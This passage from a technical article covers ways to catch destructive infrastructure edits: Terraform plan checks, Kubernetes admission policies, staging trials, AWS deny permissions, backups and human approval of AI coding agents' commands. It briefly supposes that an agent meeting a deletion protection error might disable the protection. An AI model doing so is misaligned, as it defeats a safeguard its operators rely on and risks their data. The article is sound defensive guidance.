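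```json
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.education",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": { "storage_encrypted": false },
    "after": { "storage_encrypted": true },
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  },
  "action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
}
```

`actions` lists what Terraform will do to the object, in order, and `replace_paths` lists the attributes that forced the replacement. With `create_before_destroy`, the actions would be `["create", "delete"]`, and for a removed block they would be `["delete"]`. HashiCorp chose this notation so that a program can find both kinds of replacement, as well as plain deletion, by searching for `delete`.

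The following rule does that for RDS databases, using the command-line tool `jq`:

```text
jq -e '[ .resource_changes[]
         | select(.type == "aws_db_instance")
         | select(any(.change.actions[]; . == "delete")) ]
       | length == 0' plan.json
```

If the plan deletes any RDS instance, the command prints `false` and exits with an error, so the pipeline can stop before the apply. This check stops the encryption edit, the renaming of a database block, which Terraform lists as a separate destroy and create, and the removal of a block along with its `prevent_destroy` line.

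The rule covers only one type of object, so it does not catch the servers replaced because of a new image or a shortened list. The team can add `aws_instance` and `aws_ebs_volume` to the rule, or block every deletion except those of types it has listed as harmless. Blocking by default also protects types that colleagues introduce later, but it interrupts more legitimate changes. CloudFormation users can apply a similar rule to the `Replacement` values in a change set, treating `Conditional` as `True`.

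Destructive in-place updates pass the rule. For the upgrade to PostgreSQL 15, `actions` contains only `update`. The entry also gives the old and new values, so a team can add a condition for this attribute:

```text
select(.change.before.engine_version != .change.after.engine_version)
```

The plan doesn't show that a version change can be irreversible, so someone has to know this beforehand. An update can even reset a setting that someone configured outside Terraform, if the cloud's API handles that setting in the same request as the one being updated.

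Stopping every update would cause false alarms. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when the apply made only one. A `depends_on` line had postponed a lookup until the apply, so Terraform marked everything that used the lookup's result as a possible change. The lookup then returned the same result as before.

The `resource_drift` and `complete` fields are also worth checking. `resource_drift` lists changes Terraform found in the real objects since it last saved the state, such as someone turning off deletion protection in the AWS console. If `complete` is false, another plan and apply will probably be needed, and the rule has to check that plan too.

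### Applying the plan that passed the check

If a pipeline checks a plan and then runs `terraform apply` without the saved plan file, Terraform computes a new plan. If a new machine image was published in the meantime, that plan could include a server replacement that nobody has checked. With `terraform apply tfplan`, according to HashiCorp, Terraform performs exactly the actions in the saved file.

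Terraform rejects a saved plan as stale if the state has changed since the plan was created. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, kansberry reports getting this error in a second workflow although the contents of the state file were the same. According to the reply, Terraform compares two fields of the state that the saved plan also records. The *lineage* is an identifier that Terraform chooses for a new state and keeps in all later versions, and the *serial* is a number that increases with each version. A new version of the state can therefore make the plan stale even if no object in the state has changed.

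At DataTalks.Club, the lineage would have exposed the swapped state file, because the interrupted apply had started a new state.

After a stale-plan error, the team needs a new plan, which must also pass the rule. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user with a plan a couple of days old asked what had changed. Terraform cannot compare two plans directly, so the reply suggests printing both as text and comparing the files.

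The stale-plan check does not cover the real objects. If an application fills an empty database after someone has saved the plan, or a colleague changes the database's settings in the AWS console, the state serial stays the same and Terraform accepts the plan. Applying the plan will then carry out any database deletion it contains.

### Server-side dry runs

For a custom resource, the nearest equivalent is a server-side dry run:

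```text
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f database.yaml
```

In a dry run, the API server validates the submitted object, but according to Knative, controllers do not reconcile, no Pods start, and nothing contacts external systems. The result therefore does not show whether the changed application would become ready to serve requests.

Of the edits in the table, a dry run tells you most about the change to the StatefulSet's storage size. It returns the API server's error, but doesn't show that Flux would then replace the StatefulSet. For the CloudNativePG upgrade it returns only the new image, and for the Zalando scale-down only the new number of servers.

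Only the operator can list the actions it will take later. When SchemaHero holds a migration for approval, it lists the SQL it would run, but CloudNativePG's documented upgrade procedure has no such step.

A dry run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the edit. Some webhooks change things outside the submitted object. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the API server processes dry-run requests only if all webhooks explicitly declare that they have no such side effects during a dry run. An older webhook without that declaration can block the preview.

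### Admission rules that compare old and new values

The API server can also reject an edit before any operator receives it. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a built-in kind of rule, stable since version 1.30, that needs no separate webhook. One of its examples limits a Deployment to five replicas. The version below instead rejects any edit that reduces the number of servers in a Zalando database:

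```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-database-scale-down
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["acid.zalan.do"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["postgresqls"]
  validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.numberOfInstances >= oldObject.spec.numberOfInstances"
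    message: "This edit removes database servers."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: no-database-scale-down
spec:
  policyName: no-database-scale-down
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        environment: production
```

`object` is the submitted version and `oldObject` is the stored one. If a merge reduces the number of servers from five to three, the API server refuses the request, the GitOps controller reports a failed sync, and all five servers keep running. A server-side dry run evaluates the same rule, so the engineer can see the rejection message while the pull request is still open. The binding puts the policy into effect, here only in namespaces labelled as production.

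The rule covers only updates, because no old object exists when someone creates a database and `object` is empty on a deletion. An engineer could therefore still delete the whole `postgresql` resource. Preventing that requires a separate rule for `DELETE` requests.

Legitimate reductions need an exception. The expression could accept a lower number if an annotation such as `allow-scale-down-to: "3"` repeats that number. The reviewer would see in the text diff that the reduction was intentional, and the annotation would not authorise a later reduction to two. A team could also set a minimum for each environment in a separate parameter object, much as Kubernetes sets one maximum for test namespaces and another for the rest.

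A binding can use `Warn` instead of `Deny`, which lets the request through and sends a warning to the client. With GitOps the client is Argo CD or Flux, so the warning may never reach a person.

Admission rules work well when a field's old and new values show the danger. In a CloudNativePG cluster that takes its image from a catalogue, the major version is a separate number, and a rule can reject an increase. When the version is part of an image tag such as `18-minimal-trixie`, the rule first has to extract the number. The Atlas rename is harder to catch, because a rule would have to interpret two SQL definitions to find the dropped column. At CERN, the edit itself was harmless, so comparing the old and new values would not have revealed the danger.

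The Kubernetes documentation advises great caution when deploying these policies, because they are part of the cluster's control plane. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, a mistake in an expression can also block harmless edits.

### A trial on a copy

Some effects appear only when the software runs. To find them, a team can restore a recent backup to a separate system, apply the edit there and examine the result.

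The nightly restore test that Grigorev set up after the DataTalks.Club deletion produces a copy in 20 to 30 minutes. The job then stops the copy, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. He keeps the latest one partly as a replacement for production, but someone could also start it and try an upgrade on it.

A trial upgrade from PostgreSQL 14 to 15 would show whether the conversion succeeds and how long it takes. Counting the phone numbers before and after the column rename would reveal the drop. Someone who kept watching for a few minutes after the Strimzi operator reported success would see the restarts.

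The copy has to match production in whatever determines the outcome. If production deletes volumes but the Kubernetes test cluster's storage class retains them, the Zalando scale-down will look safe in the test. For Terraform, the engineer has to apply the old configuration to the test system first and then make the edit. If the engineer builds the test system directly from the edited configuration, Terraform has nothing to replace, and the plan contains only additions.

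Even a good copy usually lacks production traffic. The lock PostgreSQL holds while it rewrites a large table may disturb no one on the copy, but it would stop the application in production. The team can time the lock on the copy to estimate the outage. The copy also has to restart during the trial, which for the change of server size means setting `apply_immediately` to true on it.

A staging check could miss CERN's fault because connections to other systems are the hardest part of production to reproduce. The staging copy also needs its own credentials, because with production credentials it could change production during the trial.

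### Permissions, deletion protection and backups

All the checks so far depend on someone running them or on a rule that recognises the edit. Cloud permissions apply to every request, whichever tool sends it. AWS lets an administrator deny a single operation to the account that the pipeline or agent uses:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

With this rule, the encryption edit would fail when Terraform tried to delete the old database. At DataTalks.Club, the database would have survived the destroy command. The command could still have removed the load balancers and servers, but Terraform can rebuild those from the configuration.

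The same rule is less effective with `create_before_destroy`. Terraform would create an empty database, and could point the application to it, before failing to delete the old one. The team would have an outage but could reconnect the application to the original.

Deletion protection is weaker if whoever makes the edit can also turn it off. Grigorev notes that someone can still remove his protections from the command line, but he values the friction they add. An agent that gets a deletion protection error might respond by changing the setting. If its credentials also lack permission to delete, it still can't delete the resource.

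Permissions work less well for in-place changes. AWS uses the same modify operation to change an RDS database's version and its server size, so denying that operation would block harmless edits too. In PostgreSQL, a user who can alter a table can normally also drop its columns, so the Atlas operator cannot do its ordinary work without permission to delete data.

Restricting the editor's account also does not restrict the operator, which has its own credentials. Removing the operator's permission to delete storage claims would protect the claims, but CloudNativePG needs that permission to rebuild replicas during a major upgrade. Limiting the number of deletions is a compromise.

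For agents, restricting access is still better than listing forbidden commands, as Grigorev argued in his interview with Rootly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, reached a similar conclusion after reading test results for an automated command filter. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Backups help in every case that lost data, if the deletion does not reach them. They need to be outside the Terraform state, and preferably in an account that neither the editor nor the operator can write to. Grigorev's exported copies are in S3 with versioning turned on, so earlier versions remain if someone deletes a file. A backup does not prevent the outage, and the team loses any data written after the backup was made.

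### When approvals become routine

Plan rules, admission rules and migration reviews all end in a request for a person's approval. The main objection is that people who approve many requests stop reading them.

Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, has published the largest data on this. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

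An automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that filter the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a prepared environment, where their own databases were not at risk. Willison accepts that constant confirmation prompts do not lead to safe behaviour but points out that the filter let 11% of the commands through.

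scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players did better in a browser game about approving agents' commands, missing about one threat in three across 40,000 plays. Some of the game's questions had no clear answer. For example, a command that reads a user's shell settings reveals passwords only if the user stores them there. Likewise, Grigorev could not have learned from the words `terraform destroy` which objects the command would delete.

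But most actions need no approval, and a team should reserve it for irreversible actions on stored data. Such actions appear to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 0.8% of 998,481 individual agent actions as irreversible. It mostly did so without seeing what came before or after an action, so it could have misjudged a command like `terraform destroy`.

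*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* estimates that 8.5% of human pull requests that edit infrastructure destroy or replace an object that holds data, or might do so. The share is 4.5% where only the commits reveal an agent's involvement and 1.6% where the agent is openly identified. At the human rate, a team that merges 20 infrastructure pull requests a week would have to examine about two of them closely.

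Those estimates are tentative because the sample used to validate the labels contained only three destructive changes. A language model assigned the labels using only the title, description and text diff, without a Terraform plan or a running system. It could easily have missed a replacement caused by a shortened list or a new machine image, so the true shares may be higher.

People also seem to consider plans more carefully than single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. This suggests that users read a plan before answering, though they may reject it because they dislike its approach, not because they notice a danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

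Stepping in only when an agent does something wrong is a poor substitute for these approvals. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That can work while an agent edits files, but a single request can delete a database, and interrupting the agent afterwards is too late.

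An approval request for a deletion should list the objects that will lose data and give the time of the last backup that someone has restored successfully. Terraform's saved plan can supply the list of objects, and a generated migration can show which columns it drops. No tool produces such a list from the edit for a CloudNativePG upgrade, so the team has to decide in advance that every new major version needs approval and write that into an admission rule.
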